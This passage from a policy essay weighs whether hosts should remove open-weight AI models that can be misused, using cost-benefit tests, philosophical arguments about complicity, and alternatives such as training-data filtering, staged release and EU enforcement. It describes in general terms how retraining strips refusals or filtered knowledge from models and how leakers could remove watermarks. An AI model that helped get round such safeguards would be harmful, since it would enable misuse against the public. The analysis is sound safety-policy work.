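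There is no fixed point at which a disproportion becomes gross. In separate guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE cites rules of thumb that its nuclear specialists took from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, costs could be up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, the factor was two when the risk was low and ten when it was high. The takedown in the example has costs twice its benefits, so it fails the plain test but passes the British one at a factor of three and is exactly at the limit at a factor of two.

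HSE also advises companies to vary their assumptions, particularly when they use a cost-benefit analysis to argue that they needn't do more. The results below keep the cost at 2,000 units and vary the guesses about misusers. "Passes" means the host should take the model down.

| Assumption | Harm prevented | Cost divided by harm prevented | Plain test | British test, factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
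| No capable actors deterred | 600 | 3.3 | Fails | Fails |
| 2% of capable actors deterred | 1,000 | 2.0 | Fails | Passes |
| 5% of capable actors deterred | 1,600 | 1.25 | Fails | Passes |
| 2% deterred, and the model also makes novices dangerous | 13,000 | 0.15 | Passes | Passes |

The choice of test changes the answer only in the two middle rows. Someone who believes a model makes thousands of novices dangerous will favour the takedown under either test, so people who argue about which test is right may actually disagree about how many novices the model makes dangerous.

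The tests also differ when evidence is missing. Under the British test, the owner has to prove that a precaution isn't worth its cost. A host held to that test couldn't defend leaving a model up by saying that nobody has measured what share of users a takedown would deter. A plain cost-benefit test doesn't presume that the precaution is worthwhile, so a host that doubts the benefit can wait for better evidence.

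However, the analogy with a mine is imperfect. A mining company creates the danger, profits from the mine and pays for the props that hold up the roof, so it seems fair to ask it to spend somewhat more than the value of the harm it prevents. A host is in a similar position when it pays for its moderators' time, but most of the losses from a takedown fall on researchers, hospitals and other users who did nothing to create the risk. It is much harder to justify making them lose three pounds to save somebody else one.

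If a takedown weakens network defenders or makes officials complacent, people get hurt who otherwise wouldn't have been. That harm should be subtracted from the benefit, not counted as part of the sacrifice. Suppose it makes up 800 of the 2,000 units of sacrifice. The benefit then falls from 1,000 units to 200, and the sacrifice falls to 1,200. The ratio of sacrifice to benefit rises from two to six, so the takedown no longer passes at a factor of three, though it still passes at the factor of ten for high risks to the public. Anyone using the British test should do this subtraction first, because otherwise the multiplier can favour measures that do more harm than they prevent.

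### Do mirrors excuse a host?

A host might reply that this arithmetic doesn't apply to its decision, because deleting a model makes no difference when others will go on supplying it.

Politicians use the same defence for selling weapons. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* gives the example of Philip Hammond, Britain's foreign secretary when Hong Kong police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014. Hammond called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", since Hong Kong could have bought it from the United States.

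The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), distinguished several versions of this excuse, including the claim that a person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so on their next raid each bandit takes only one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now does noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, equal to one whole lunch, and called this the principle of divisibility.

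Voting works differently, because when a candidate wins by a thousand votes, one more supporter staying home would have changed nothing apart from side effects.

Hosting a model resembles both cases. Whether a copy exists anywhere is like an election, because deleting one mirror doesn't change the result while another survives. How easily people can find a copy is a matter of degree, like the beans. Each popular host that lists the model makes it a little easier to find, and is responsible for part of the resulting misuse even if nobody can trace a particular crime to its page. The excuse that other copies exist is therefore much better for a model that only determined people want than for one that attracts casual users.

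Another version of the excuse is that someone else will do the job anyway. Glover's example was a scientist who takes a post in a chemical weapons laboratory because an equally good candidate would otherwise get it. Glover didn't think it helped to reply, as people often do, "What if everyone did the same?" If "the same" means taking a job that someone else would otherwise take, then it makes no difference if everyone does it. If the description leaves out what other people will do, acting on it can lead to disaster, as when one country disarms and its rivals don't.

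Glover looked instead for the side effects of refusing. The scientist who refused could do useful research elsewhere, might influence colleagues, and could campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects build on themselves, and Glover called these spirals. For example, a small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, so it loses more votes at the next election.

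If one large host refuses to carry models made to undress people, it can press others to do the same and make it harder for them to call such models normal. Each refusal could add to that pressure. Tensor.Art restricted celebrity models two months after Civitai banned them, but payment processors were pressing both sites, so the timing isn't good evidence that Tensor.Art followed Civitai.

Glover also considered a principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that people should not help a lie into the world, even if it will get there without them. On this view, a host should stop supplying a harmful model even if others continue to supply it. Glover was unconvinced, because people who put their own innocence first may leave others to suffer the consequences. The same objection would apply to a host that deleted GLM-5.2 to avoid any part in cybercrime and left hospitals without a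 tool for defending themselves.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, questioned whether anyone can be implicated in a wrong without making some difference to it. He argued that accomplices do make a difference, through what the main wrongdoer does. If that's right, a host can't settle whether it is complicit by pointing out that its users commit the crimes. It has to ask whether its copy of the model made a difference to what they did.

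A popular host's copy of a model almost certainly enables some misuse that would not have happened without it. Suppose a thousand people misuse a model they downloaded from the host, and each had only a 1% chance of giving up if the page had been missing. On average, ten of them would have given up. If their decisions were independent, the chance that none would have given up is about 1 in 23,000. The claim that hosting the model made no difference holds only if the deterred share is zero. Critics of takedowns rarely argue that, and instead claim that the share is low among capable actors.

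The share could be close to zero when other versions are equally easy to find. But a host such as Hugging Face can't defend keeping one uncensored version of GLM-5.3 by pointing to another on its own site, because it could delete both.

Christensen adds that a supplier has a duty to check whether its supply makes a difference. In one of his examples, an official approves an arms sale without consulting the evidence, which would have correctly shown that the sale made no difference. The official still seems to have acted wrongly. Similarly, a host should at least search briefly for mirrors of a model before citing them as a reason to keep hosting it.

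Christensen's main argument is about what a sale expresses. If one supplier replaces another, victims may face the same number of weapons, but the expressive harm grows with each supplier that takes part. This argument fits sexual deepfakes well, since a woman who finds a model of her face on three websites can reasonably feel wronged by all three, even if the other two would have offered it without the third. The argument has much less force for biological weapons, because what matters to potential victims is whether somebody succeeds.

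Mirrors don't generally excuse a popular host from responsibility for the models it carries. The host has a good reason to remove models made or advertised for abuse, since lawful users lose little. It has a weaker reason to remove a general-purpose model, because removal would also make access harder for the researchers and hospitals that use it. These reasons apply to the host's own choices, but a government that wants to order a takedown still has to show that the order would do enough good.

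### Measures that could achieve more

Even a justified takedown may be a poor choice if another measure would prevent more harm or leave lawful users better off. Most alternatives have to be in place before people copy the weights.

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The weights then lack that knowledge, and so does every mirrored copy. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a paper by researchers at AISI, describes this as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that give outsiders full access.

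Even a small fall in a model's ability can matter. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test and its new one would score 90%, but filtering out material about cyberattacks lowers that to 80%. The filtering removes only a sixth of the improvement, but it doubles the failure rate from 10% to 20%. If an attack had ten steps and the score were the chance of completing each one, the chance of completing them all would fall from 35% to 11%. Real attacks aren't that simple, since an attacker can retry a failed step.

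Filtering training data has had some success in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining. AISI, which took part in the study, reports that filtering resisted such retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training, without much loss of performance. The filtered models withstood thousands of steps of retraining, according to Casper and colleagues, whereas the best of the other defences last several hundred when outsiders test them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Some of the people reporting these results also worked on the study, so independent replication would be useful.

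Capable actors can get round filtering too. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although an attacker also needs suitable training material. A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions if someone gave it a relevant textbook or paper. How well filtering works also depends on the subject and the developer's skill. It seems to work when a developer removes a whole scientific field, but not for narrow topics or for a model's willingness to refuse. OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective when they tried it on gpt-oss. Hacking is especially awkward to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

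Even so, filtering has a clear advantage over a takedown in stopping low-skill users, since finding a mirror doesn't help them. They have to wait for a more skilled person to retrain the model and upload the result. Taking down that upload is then useful again, and it does little harm to lawful users because they can keep the filtered version.

A developer can release a model in stages, first giving access to selected testers, then to customers through its own service, and publishing the weights only at the end, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Until then, even capable actors can't download the weights, though they might steal them. The developer can watch for unexpected misuse and stop before the final stage. Lawful users have to wait, and those without the right connections usually wait longest.

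Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate stage in which users run part of a model on their own machines and the developer keeps the remaining layers on a server. Switching off the server would disable the model for everyone, unlike a takedown of published weights. The method isn't ready to replace open release because constant communication between the two parts makes the model slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

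A host could ask people to prove who they are before downloading a risky model. Most lawful users could still get it, and the check might deter even a capable criminal who fears being traced. But a single approved user can pass the files on. Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and in March 2023, about a week after it announced the model, someone posted them on 4chan. Developers could discourage leaks by putting a different hidden mark in each person's copy, but a skilled leaker may be able to remove it. Identity checks also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and they do little once another site hosts the files without a check.

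If two hosts each justify keeping a model by pointing to the other's copy, neither will delete it. They can solve this by acting together, and research on piracy suggests that closing many sources at once also stops more people. The hosts would need a way to recognise copies that someone has compressed or converted. Researchers have developed methods that use a model's weights to infer which model it descends from. These could identify an altered copy under an unrelated name, but not one whose maker has disguised it well enough. AISI thinks the main obstacle is probably getting hosts to build such methods into their platforms.

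Joint deletion creates more friction for low-skill users, but it also increases the loss to lawful users and hardly affects a capable actor who has already saved the files. It therefore makes most sense for models with few lawful uses. For other models, AISI suggests that the developer could replace the withdrawn version with a safer one, which would give lawful users an alternative and help make the old version obsolete.

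Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold talks with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

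Article 93 applies to providers, who develop a model and put it on the market. A website that only stores other people's files generally isn't a provider. Someone who modifies a model can become one if the changes are significant enough, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could therefore use Article 93 to make a developer delete its official page without affecting most mirrors.

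### How much credit does a takedown deserve in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer's safety case for an open-weight model relies on hosts being able to remove dangerous versions when problems appear, it should count takedowns only as protection against the groups they deter.

In the invented example, the takedown stopped about 60% of the people who might misuse the model. A careless developer could apply that percentage to the whole 21,000 units of harm and report that 8,400 remain. But most of those people were casual abusers, who together accounted for only 1,000 units. Their harm falls to 400 and the capable actors' harm falls from 20,000 to 19,600, so 20,000 units actually remain. If society would tolerate 10,000 units, the model would pass on the careless calculation even though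 the true remainder is twice the limit.

A cautious safety case would assume that the barrier deters no capable actors unless the developer had evidence that some of them give up, because a developer arguing that a model is safe should have to support its numbers. In the example, that means leaving out the 400 units capable actors contributed. A host deciding whether to delete a model can use its best guess, so it can still count the deterrence of capable actors, which can be valuable even if only 2% of them give up.

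Takedowns also stop some of the same people as other safeguards. Suppose a model's refusals stop 60% of casual abusers and a takedown of its uncensored versions would also stop 60%. Together they would stop 84% if they worked independently, but only 60% if they stopped the same people. The overlap is probably large, because someone who gives up when a model refuses is also likely to give up when a download link is dead. A developer that treats the two as independent will therefore overstate the case for a takedown.

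Any remaining credit has to be dated, because it shrinks sharply once a comparable model comes out. A developer that plans before release to rely on takedowns also has to show that hosts would act, how quickly they could find the copies, and how many people would have downloaded the model by then. If hosts would need a month and most of the people who want the model would download it in the first week, the developer should expect very little benefit from takedowns.
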